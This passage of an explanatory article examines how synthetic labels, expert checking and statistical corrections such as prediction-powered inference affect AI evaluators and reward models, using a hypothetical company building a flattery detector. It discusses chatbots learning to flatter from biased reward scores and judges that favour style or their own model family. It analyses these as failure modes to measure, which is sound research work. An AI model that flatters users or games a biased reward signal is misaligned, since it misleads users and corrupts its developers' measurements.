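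At the other extreme, Nasrabadi aimed to have people review almost every synthetic example, but doesn't report how many they reviewed, how many labels they changed or how many reviewers there were. Readers therefore can't tell how often the generator was wrong, and other developers can't use the result to plan a review.

*AlphaDiana* (2026), which uses a language model to label the errors that AI agents make, is a better example to follow. Two people labelled the same cases separately. They agreed on 86.8% of 714 decisions (95% interval 84.5% to 89.2%), and the model's labels matched theirs on 88.0% (86.0% to 89.9%). The intervals account for several decisions being about the same problem. The researchers also chose five extra cases because they involved a rare type of error, and left these out of the main figures.

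None of this takes much space, and Mei and colleagues print a sample paragraph to show this. A similar paragraph for the flattery data might read: "Two experts who had not seen the existing labels checked 436 of the 10,000 examples, drawn at random, and found 13 wrong labels (3%, 95% interval 2% to 5%). In a further 100 examples, drawn at random from those in the dialect, they found 40 wrong labels."

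## Does expert checking produce a better evaluator?

Correcting labels improves a dataset, but an evaluator trained on it may barely change. In Wu's experiment, reward models lost less than a percentage point of accuracy when a tenth of their labels, chosen at random, were wrong. To find out whether checking produces a better evaluator, researchers have to train evaluators on checked and unchecked data and compare them. Few have done so, and the checkers were mostly trained annotators or crowdworkers, not experts.

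The largest of these studies found that human checking helped a great deal, but several smaller ones found that many unchecked labels did about as well as a few human labels.

### How Skywork divided the work

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes eight reward models trained on preference pairs from more than 40 public collections. Language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. The pool held 40 million pairs, too many for people to read, so the researchers had people label a small part of it and used those labels to guide how they handled the rest.

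The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. A language model described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what to look for in a good answer. Annotators then chose the better answer in some pairs, which gave gold labels, and language models supplied silver labels for others. Each round worked like this:

1. Train a reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
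2. Search the unlabelled pool for pairs similar to the gold pairs that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
3. Show several language models each new pair, together with up to eight similar gold pairs and their labels, and combine the models' verdicts into a silver label.
4. Add the new gold and silver labels to the data and start again.

The number of similar pairs retrieved depends on p, the probability that the reward model assigns to the gold label. If p is 0.5 or less, the search retrieves eight pairs. Otherwise it retrieves 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a gold pair with p = 0.6 adds four new pairs and one with p = 0.95 adds one. If the flattery company's evaluator preferred "Three months is a realistic target" to the honest reply, the next round would contain more pairs about overoptimistic plans. The labelling models would also receive the experts' judgement of the café answer.

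The second stage was fully automated. The researchers trained another reward model on the gold labels alone. They kept a pair if this gold reward model and either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage agreed with the pair's existing label. This left 26 million pairs.

People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, or under 2% of the final total. The true figure may be much lower, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 altogether. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, those annotations would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

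### What the human labels added

The researchers tested parts of the method during the first round, starting from a reward model trained on an existing collection. Filtering the new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, while human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar gold pairs produced a score 0.9 points higher than plain model labelling, so gold labels can also improve the silver labels on similar pairs.

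How the annotators worked mattered even more. Those who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. When annotators also had the model-written descriptions and guidelines, the score reached 72.1. It rose to 74.2 under the full protocol, which required annotators to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, and allowed them to consult leading chatbots as long as they made the final decision themselves.

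The three groups of pairs were different samples, and reward models trained on them before any checking differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided review is therefore weak evidence that the review helped, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is too large to be explained by differences between the samples.

These results leave it unclear how much of the gain came from the human annotators. Most of it appeared only when annotators had guidelines and tools, and the tests didn't include language models working alone with the same tools. For many factual questions, a language model had also marked each answer correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. Schroeder and colleagues found that such suggestions can strongly influence people's labels, so some of the gold labels may reflect the model's judgement rather than the annotator's.

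A longer comparison gives better evidence that human guidance mattered. Over all eight rounds, the researchers also filtered the same pairs using only language models and the best reward model, without any gold examples. In some runs, they reversed the labels that seemed wrong and trained on those pairs too, instead of discarding them.

| Training data | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
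|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered by models alone, with wrong labels reversed | 70.5 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, with wrong labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Human guidance added 4.8 points when the researchers only removed pairs and 8.5 when they also reversed labels. These figures may understate its value, because the main method had already used gold labels to select many of the pairs in the model-only runs. Reversing labels added 4 points with human guidance and almost nothing without it, presumably because a reversal helps only if the original label was wrong.

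With an early version of the dataset, training on another 12 million unfiltered pairs did not produce a better model than the starting one. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion.

The researchers also asked people to judge samples of the second stage's decisions. People agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. When first-generation Skywork reward models did the filtering instead, people agreed with at most 72% of the decisions to keep a label and 61% of the decisions to reverse one.

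The choice of pairs to label is a more serious limitation for the flattery company. Annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where they couldn't tell which answer was better. An expert checking flattery would spend much of their time on such unclear cases, for instance an accurate answer surrounded by praise. Skywork's results don't show how much labelling these cases would help.

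### Did it reduce bias towards style?

Most of the benchmarks in *Skywork-Reward-V2* measure accuracy, but RM-Bench also tests for bias towards style. It includes hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and easy pairs, where the right answer does.

| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
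| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with reversed pairs added | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

With the same base model, accuracy on hard pairs rose from about chance to 86.5%. A reward model trained with OffsetBias, which targeted style-related biases, reached only 56.9%. But the three V2 models in the middle of the table all learned from the same 26 million pairs, and the smallest still scored 35 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones, so good data evidently doesn't stop a small model from relying on style.

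The researchers didn't repeat the style test with and without human checking. The new dataset was also more than 300 times the size of the first Skywork collection, so the improvement could have come from the checking, the volume or both. Wrong labels seem to have been part of the problem, since adding about 14 million discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised accuracy on hard pairs by another 7 points (last row). Perhaps many of the original labels had favoured the more elaborate answer.

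No comparable test covers flattery or the treatment of different groups of people.

### When unchecked labels do as well

The 48,330 media-bias labels mentioned earlier come from *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling* (Horych, Mandl and colleagues, 2025). Three small open models voted on whether each news sentence used loaded wording. The researchers showed the models up to eight similar sentences as examples, drawn from a pool of 100 with human labels. They then trained a classifier on about 34,000 of the model-labelled sentences and compared it with one trained on 3,000 sentences from BABE, an expert-labelled dataset.

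The table gives both classifiers' scores on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes into account true and false positives and true and false negatives. A perfect classifier scores 1 and guessing scores 0. BASIL is a separate dataset that neither classifier was trained on.

| Labeller or classifier | Training sentences | BABE | BASIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three labelling models | | 0.614 | |
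| Vote of the three models | | 0.639 | |
| Classifier trained on the models' labels | 34,000 | 0.662 | 0.205 |
| Classifier trained on the models' labels | 3,000 | 0.638 | 0.201 |
| Classifier trained on expert labels | 3,000 | 0.678 | 0.174 |

The classifier trained on 34,000 silver labels beat the models that labelled its data and came close to the classifier trained on expert labels. It did better than the expert-trained classifier on BASIL, but both did badly there, with only about one in six of the sentences each flagged counting as biased wording. When each classifier was trained on 3,000 sentences, the expert-trained one did clearly better on BABE. That test somewhat favours the expert-trained classifier because it learned from the same dataset.

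Horych and colleagues also changed sentences in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict. When they swapped one minority for another, the classifier trained on silver labels passed 85.2% of the tests and the one trained on expert labels passed 89.5%. The expert-trained classifier also did slightly better when they changed place names or replaced names with pronouns. But when they inserted loaded words into neutral sentences, the expert-trained classifier detected the change in only 41.3% of cases, compared with 66.4% for the silver-trained one. Overall scores on BABE barely reflected these differences.

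Unchecked labels did even better in the study of TikTok comments. Hakimi and colleagues trained some classifiers on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 and others on 3,800 labels from crowdworkers, which cost over ten times as much. The GPT-5.2 labels produced the better classifier for three of four base models. Where their lead was largest, the macro-F1 score was 77.1, compared with 72.6 for the crowdworkers' labels. When both sets had 3,800 labels, GPT-5.2's were still about as good as the crowdworkers' or better.

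But a single crowdworker labelled each of those training comments, and the crowdworkers often disagreed with one another. GPT-5.2 also had a carefully designed prompt that split the decision into two questions. The study therefore shows that a strong model can replace one crowdworker, which is much easier than replacing an expert.

In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), classifiers trained on 1,497 human-labelled tweets scored 2.9 to 3.3 F1 points higher than those trained on the same number of model-labelled tweets. Using 11,451 model-labelled tweets, which cost less than $0.70 to label, narrowed the gap to 1.1 to 2.3 points but did not close it. This is roughly what one would expect if the model's labels contain both noise and bias.

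Two further comparisons favour unchecked labels, but only weakly:

- In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), which concerns international accounting rules, 4,930 pairs on which several language models agreed did better than 1,616 human-checked pairs on rules absent from the training data. There were only 25 such rules, and the advantage amounted to one rule for one version of the classifier and four for the other. The human-checked pairs did better on familiar rules.
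- *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) found that extra data with a model's labels beat extra data with human labels in 12 of 18 tests. If the two were equally good and the tests independent, one side would still win at least 12 about a quarter of the time.

The comments, tweets and news sentences in these studies were all real, so the results support using unchecked labels on real text but don't show that unchecked generated text is safe.

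### Sending only some examples to people

If human labels are better but expensive, a company can reserve them for the examples that models get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried this with two public sets of preference pairs, one of chatbot conversations and one of summaries. GPT-4o labelled all the pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o and treated the groups differently:

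- Where the reward model strongly agreed, they trusted the label.
- Where it disagreed, they obtained human labels.
- Where it disagreed most strongly, they reversed the label without asking anyone.

They trained a new reward model on the trusted pairs and the human-labelled pairs, counting each human label four times, and repeated the process. With human labels for 6% of the conversations, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With human labels for 7% of the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

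Checking the same number of pairs at random achieved far less. If GPT-4o mislabels a quarter of the pairs, correcting the errors in a random 6% raises label accuracy only from 75% to 76.5%.

The human labels were necessary but not sufficient. In a test that started from GPT-4o mini's labels on the conversations, five rounds without human labels raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Accuracy reached 75.8% when human labels were added without extra weight and doubtful pairs were kept, and 87.7% with the full method. Evidently, a few corrected labels can have little effect when thousands of others remain uncorrected.

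The accuracy figures are probably too high, because some of the "human" labels came from a reward model. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a reward model on the datasets' existing labels, then reversed the 20% to 25% that conflicted with its predictions. Every label used to measure accuracy therefore matched a reward model's predictions, which would make those labels easier for another reward model to learn. The reversals improved chatbots trained on the data, so many were probably correct. Even so, the study doesn't show that experts' own labels on 6% of a dataset can replace their labels on all of it.

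As with other disagreement-first methods, people rarely see the errors that the models share. If GPT-4o and the reward model both favour flattering answers, the wrong labels go into the trusted group. The researchers planned to check under 0.1% of the data from that group, or fewer than ten of the flattery company's 10,000 examples. Skywork's method is safer here because it looks for disagreement between the reward model and people's labels. It can find a bias that all the models share if the gold pairs include examples of it.

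Low confidence can also be a poor guide to which cases experts should check. Hakimi and colleagues tried four ways of choosing the most informative comments to label, and none was reliably better than choosing at random, though the researchers had already filtered the comments for relevance. Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when wrong. They gave more than 90% confidence to between 11% and 39% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to its experts would therefore miss more errors with a classifier trained on model labels.

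In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to help choose which pairs people should label. They collected human and model labels for 10,000 pairs, and the model learned to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on any given mixture of the two. The mixtures it chose led to better reward models than either kind of label alone, and the method also worked on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or had moderately complex aims, perhaps because models can handle the simplest prompts and people also struggle with the hardest ones.

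Routing can save a useful amount of human labour but still leave most of the work to people. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) estimates that splitting videos between a model and human moderators could in theory save up to 38.2% of the human labour for one type of violation.

### Which labels are worth an expert's time?

Skywork's researchers relabelled their gold pairs in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals.

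| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without models | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people, with similar gold examples | 93% | 84% |

The comparison is biased towards methods that use models, because the people who made the gold labels had help from models. Models alone still came last, and the gap between them and unaided people was twice as large on subjective questions as on objective ones. Adding models to human review improved results by 6 points on objective questions and 1 point on subjective ones.

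Models' errors on subjective questions can also be large and hard to fix by changing the prompt. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a Mistral model wrongly flagged 60.4% of harmless texts as hate speech. That model and two others underestimated the share of texts opposing abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points. None of four changes to the prompt worked for every model. Agreement between models is weak evidence that their labels match people's, because Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other much better (F1 of 0.62) than either matched those of unaided people (under 0.5).

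A program can often check maths and code. FARE uses known answers and Skywork requires code to be run, so both can test these answers instead of relying on opinion. Skywork's researchers found models faster and more reliable than their annotators on such questions, partly because the annotators weren't experts in every field. A vote among all their labelling models beat their best reward model on two benchmarks of correctness, by 2.4 and 4.4 points, but did worse on the other five, most of which involve more subjective judgements. An expert's time is better spent on what a program can't test, such as whether the reasoning behind a correct answer makes sense.

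Specialised subjects don't always need experts for every label. Beck's thesis on data annotation describes a project to extract companies' CO2 emissions from PDF documents, in which non-experts resolved doubtful model labels and greatly reduced the work left for experts. But recognising biased wording or a bad medical answer takes more knowledge than finding a number on a page. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) recommends sending experts the difficult cases and having them explain their decisions in a form that models can apply to the rest.

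An overall score is least useful for judging whether expert checking was worthwhile when the errors affect rare cases. In the study by Hakimi and colleagues, for example, the over-flagging of border-control comments had a negligible effect on the classifiers' overall scores. If experts had corrected all of those labels, the classifiers would have scored hardly any better on the benchmark, but they would have wrongly flagged fewer people's comments about borders as hostile.

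## How can the finished evaluator be tested and its scores corrected?

If the flattery company tested its trained evaluator on held-back generated examples, the score would be too high, because those examples have the same faults as the training data. The test could even penalise a better evaluator. One that recognised "Three months is ambitious but achievable" as flattery would lose a mark, because the dataset labels that sentence honest.

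The company therefore needs a test that doesn't depend on the generator. A small number of expert labels will also let the company correct the evaluator's average scores, though not its individual verdicts.

### Tests that share the generator's mistakes

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a faulty answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model writes the key for a yes-or-no task, and several classifiers each get right everything that model gets right, plus some further items. The key is wrong on those further items, so each one counts against the classifiers that got it right, and the best classifier comes last. In a test on real models, Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of the questions correctly, supplied the key for ten leading models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The resulting order was very different from the true one,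 though not fully reversed.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests and then take their own. Relative to human-written benchmarks, a model's own test inflated its score by about 10% of the average model's score in maths and 6% in language understanding. Wrong labels accounted for 67% of this inflation in maths and 80% in language understanding, because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its answer key when it takes the test. The rest came from the topics and style of the questions. When several models contributed to the test and helped correct one another's labels, the correlation between its results and those of the human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. These models weren't evaluators, but an evaluator trained on a generator's labels has presumably learned many of the generator's mistakes.

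Correct labels don't remove the problem completely. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) found that reading-comprehension questions written by language models were often valid but easier for models than the human-written originals.

Biased synthetic labels may do less harm when a developer only wants to compare systems. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) examines a test collection for search engines in which GPT-4 wrote some of the queries and judged which results were relevant. GPT-4's labels gave search systems higher scores than human labels did, and on one of two measures they slightly favoured systems built on GPT models. The order of the systems changed less than their scores. This evidence is weak, though, because only 18 of the 82 queries came from GPT-4.

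Having experts label part of a test set doesn't make the whole set independent. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 sets of code used to test a judge, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. According to the paper, its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

### What a sound test contains

The test should consist of answers that real chatbots gave to real users, in the proportions in which they occur. Suppose the evaluator catches 90% of flattering answers and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. On a balanced test of 500 flattering and 500 honest answers, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 90% of its flags are right. If only 10% of real answers are flattering, then in a sample of 1,000 it correctly flags 90 of the 100 flattering answers and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 honest ones, so only half of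 its flags are right.

Experts should label the answers without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. The company can't reuse its 200 seed answers for the test, even though they are real and have expert labels, because the training data consists of variations on them. It also needs to limit how often it uses the test. If it revises the evaluator after every result and keeps the version that scores best, the score will gradually become higher than the evaluator's actual performance justifies.

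As with the training data, the company needs separate results for each language, dialect and kind of flattery that matters, and it needs extra real answers from small groups. It should report missed flattery and false alarms separately.

Counterfactual pairs can then show whether a feature such as dialect causes the errors. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for software that ranks job applicants. A language model writes a neutral résumé, then adds one signal of gender, age, place of residence, language or disability. If the same model writes both versions, it might also make the second applicant sound less qualified, which would look like bias in the ranking software. Yashwant and colleagues therefore separate the two steps and instruct the model not to change the qualifications. They also include unqualified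 applicants, to check whether a signal raises the rank of someone who should rank low.

They tried this on 100 applicants and five jobs. Applicants' scores stayed within the researchers' limits for every signal. But two measures based on the ranking gave borderline results, and one did so even for the neutral résumés. A pair test therefore needs a control. The flattery company could include rewrites that change nothing relevant and count how often the evaluator's verdict still changes. An expert should also read the pairs to check that nothing else changed.

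### Does it help to use different model families?

Yashwant and colleagues recommend using one family of models to write test data and another to score it, but they didn't test whether this helps. Preference leakage is one reason to think it would, and several papers have looked for similar effects.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that models favour themselves both when they write a test and when they score it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a translation test, translated the texts in all three tests and ranked the translations. On average, every model ranked itself first. The researchers then compared each model's average rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two. Models gained 0.09 to 0.24 places out of three on their own test when independent software did the scoring, and 0.26 to 0.55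 when they also did the scoring, so the bias from scoring a test adds to the bias from writing it.

These were translations into English from languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models write repetitive, recognisable text. The researchers call the effect near zero on ordinary chatbot tasks in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than the others ranked it, much the same as in the translations from Bemba.

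Studies of judges grading existing answers disagree about whether family matters:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, after allowing for the quality of the answers. Llama and Mistral judges didn't.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were slightly more lenient towards their own families.
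- *CoEval* (2026) ranked models with a panel of judges. Leaving out every judge from the same company as the model under test changed no ranking and moved no score by more than 0.016.
- In *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a Qwen judge gave a related Qwen model 3.27 out of 5, lower than the 3.80 that people gave it. The judge was stricter than people with every family.

In *User as Code* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash judged systems that all used Gemini 3 Flash to write their answers. A Claude judge gave scores up to 6 points lower but kept the main rankings. The matching rankings are weak evidence against favouritism towards Gemini, because such favouritism would have raised all the systems' scores.

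Switching model families also won't remove a bias that most families have. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) had a second model audit the verdicts of a Qwen judge. An auditor from the Qwen family recovered only part of the accuracy the judge had lost to misleading cues, and which auditor from another family did best depended on the type of bias. On subjective questions with a cue that invited sycophancy, none of the judges averaged more than 60% correct. A company that replaces one such judge with another could still have an evaluator that is easily swayed by flattery. Using different families costs little and probably helps, but only expert labels can show how much bias remains.

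### Correcting an average with a few expert labels

Suppose the company now uses its evaluator to measure how often a new chatbot avoids flattery. The evaluator passes 80% of 10,000 answers, but the company knows it misses some flattery. An estimate based only on a few hundred expert-labelled answers would be unbiased but imprecise. Prediction-powered inference combines the expert labels with the evaluator's scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a way to get valid margins of error without assuming anything about the model that makes the predictions.

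The method takes the evaluator's average over all the items and adds the average difference between expert and evaluator on a small random sample:

corrected average = evaluator's average on all items + average of (expert − evaluator) on the sample

Experts label 200 of the answers, drawn at random. They pass 70% of these and the evaluator passes 78%, so the corrected rate is

80% + (70% − 78%) = 72%

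The same sum can be written as 70% + (80% − 78%). The experts' result for the 200 answers is 70%, but the evaluator's verdicts suggest that these answers were slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate rises by 2 points.

The margin of error depends on how much the expert and the evaluator differ from answer to answer. Suppose the evaluator wrongly passes 10% of the answers and wrongly fails 2%. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the difference is −1 for 10% of the answers, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The evaluator's average over 10,000 answers adds very little uncertainty, so the 95% margin is

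1.96 × √(0.1136/200 + 0.16/10,000) ≈ 4.7 points

With the 200 expert labels alone, it would be

1.96 × √(0.21/200) ≈ 6.4 points

The company would need about 360 expert labels to get a margin of 4.7 points without the evaluator.

There are other ways to correct the score. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds on how often the judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones. In the example, the evaluator passes 68 of every 70 honest answers (97.1%) and 10 of every 30 flattering ones (33.3%). In its simplest form, this kind of correction gives

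(80% − 33.3%) / (97.1% − 33.3%) ≈ 73%

This relies on the two rates being the same in the full set as in the sample.

A developer can also try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, from the scores directly. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that removing a judge's preference for length made it worse at finding the best texts on two datasets where longer texts really did rank higher. Prediction-powered inference measures the total error against the experts' judgments, so the developer doesn't have to decide which features are biases.

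### ARES, an early system built this way

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) combined synthetic training data with this correction to evaluate systems that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. A language model read passages and wrote questions and answers about them. For bad examples, the researchers paired questions with the wrong passages or answers, or had the model write an answer that contradicted the passage. They used the data to train small judges that checked whether the retrieved passage was relevant, whether the answer stuck to it, and whether the answer addressed the question. They then used about 300 human labels to correct the judges' averages.

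The method was tested on nine mock systems with known success rates from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 points. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, measured how well each method recovered the systems' order. Averaged over 12 tests, tau was 0.83 using 150 human labels per system, 0.88 using the synthetic-data judges alone, and 0.92 using the corrected judges. The corrected judges used 300 human labels in total, compared with 1,350 for the human-only method.

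Much of that saving comes from using one set of labels for all nine systems. Strictly, the correction needs a random sample of each system's output, because a judge may overrate one system more than another. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also used the human labels to decide when to stop training the judges, so a judge may do slightly better on those examples than on new ones. That would make the correction too small.

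The number of human labels strongly affected the ranking. When the judges assessed passages for one set of questions, tau rose from 0.44 with 100 labels to 0.72 with 150 and 1.0 with 400. Replacing the human labels with 500 from GPT-4 made the ranking worse in five of six tests. GPT-4's labels contain errors, so using them to correct the scores moves the scores towards GPT-4's labels instead of people's.

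The judges also needed text similar to their training data to rank systems well. Those trained on English questions and passages ranked systems poorly in other languages (0.33) and on computer code (0.28), even with the correction.

### How many labels does the correction save?

The number of expert labels saved depends on how closely the evaluator's scores follow the experts' from item to item. If their correlation is ρ and there are plenty of unlabelled items, the method reduces the number of expert labels needed for the same precision by a fraction of about ρ². With a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 25% fewer labels.

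The simple formula above doesn't always achieve this, because a poor evaluator can add more noise than it removes. Later versions multiply the evaluator's contribution by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, and estimate the best weight from the labelled sample. In the example, the best weight is about 0.77, which reduces the margin from 4.7 points to 4.5.

In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (ICML 2025), Zhou, Song and Zanette measured the saving for one of the most common tasks, estimating how often people prefer one chatbot to another. They used human preferences from MT-Bench and from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers.

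| Evaluator | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Labels saved, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork after fine-tuning | 24.8% | 12.6% |

The fine-tuned model learned from people's choices between chatbots other than the one being tested, so a developer could train it before a new chatbot arrives. With this model, a team that would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs 752. Preferences between chatbot answers are partly a matter of taste, which limits how well any evaluator can predict them. A team can use a small labelled sample to estimate how many labels it would save before paying for the rest.

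The saving was larger for search results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) adapted the method to precision at 4, the share of the top four results that are relevant. People label individual results, but precision at 4 is calculated for a whole query, so the method computes the expected score from the judge's probability that each result is relevant. With 30 human-labelled examples and 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, the standard error fell from 4.45 to 3.50, about the same as with 48 human-labelled examples alone. The judging cost $946, a lot for the equivalent of 18 more labels, but 3,000 judged queries worked almost as well.

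Divekar also tested the method on a shopping site with 100 human labels, which took experts two hours. The method picked the best of three versions of the search system, and a live trial confirmed that this version raised daily sales by about 4%. The judge's uncorrected scores couldn't separate the three. This is encouraging, although a random guess would have had a one-in-three chance of picking the winner.

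A developer choosing among several evaluators can rank them by how many human labels they save. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) does this for machine translation. When two systems translate the same texts, the saving depends on how closely the evaluator's score differences follow the human ones. Overrating both systems equally doesn't reduce the saving. Even an evaluator whose differences consistently point the wrong way can save labels, because its scores can be given a negative weight.

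### The limit on savings for strong models

Dorner and colleagues prove that these savings are limited when the model under test is good. If the judge agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the model succeeds, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The theorem assumes random sampling, true verdicts of pass or fail, and a judge that agrees with those verdicts at least 50% of the time. If the judge also answers pass or fail, the theorem covers every unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box.

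The table compares the chatbot from the example with a better one that rarely flatters. Experts label 200 answers from each.

| | Chatbot in the example | Better chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the experts pass | 70% | 95% |
| Evaluator wrongly passes | 10% | 3% |
| Evaluator wrongly fails | 2% | 4% |
| Agreement with experts | 88% | 93% |
| Margin with expert labels alone | 6.4 points | 3.0 points |
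| Margin with the simple correction | 4.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Margin with the best weight | 4.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Expert labels that would give the same margin | about 390 | about 220 |

The evaluator agrees with the experts more often on the better chatbot, but it saves almost no expert labels there, and the simple correction widens the margin of error. The better chatbot flatters in 5% of its answers, while the evaluator misjudges 7% of them, so the evaluator's mistakes outnumber the flattering answers. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how many labels an evaluator will save.

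The limit doesn't apply to the chatbot in the example, because 88% agreement is higher than its 70% pass rate. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model under test could at best make each label worth four. This can happen when judging is much easier than the task, or when a strong judge tests a weak model. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments with pass-or-fail judges, the value of a label more than doubled only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped a little, and stratified sampling rarely raised the gain above a factor of two for the strongest models.

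Flattery may be easier to detect than to avoid. If so, the evaluator could cut the number of expert labels the company needs by more than half. But as chatbots flatter less, the company will probably need nearly as many expert labels as it would without an evaluator.

### What the correction leaves biased

The corrected rate of 72% doesn't show which answers are flattery, and the evaluator still gives the wrong verdict on about 1,200 of the 10,000 answers (12%). Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which a judge was right on only 62.5% of answers but the corrected average was 47.8%, close to the true 45.8%. An evaluator like that could help compare two systems, but it is too inaccurate for deciding which individual answers to block.

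A correction for the whole dataset can also make the figure for a subgroup less accurate. Suppose the evaluator passes too many answers overall, but too few in the dialect whose forms of address it mistakes for flattery. It passes 40% of the answers in that dialect, while experts would pass 70%. Subtracting the overall correction of 8 points gives 32%, which is even further from the experts' figure. To correct the dialect's average, the company would need a separate sample of answers in that dialect, as in the audit of the training data.

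The correction also doesn't help when a developer uses the evaluator's scores as rewards to train a chatbot. If the evaluator scores flattering answers two points too high and the developer subtracts the average error from every score, a flattering answer keeps the same lead over an honest one, so the chatbot still learns to flatter. As the chatbot flatters more, the evaluator is likely to overrate more of its answers, and the 200 expert labels from before the training no longer show how large the error is. Divekar warns that the correction can fail in this way whenever the labelled sample and the new data come from different distributions. To measure the trained chatbot, the developer's experts would have to label a fresh sample of its answers.
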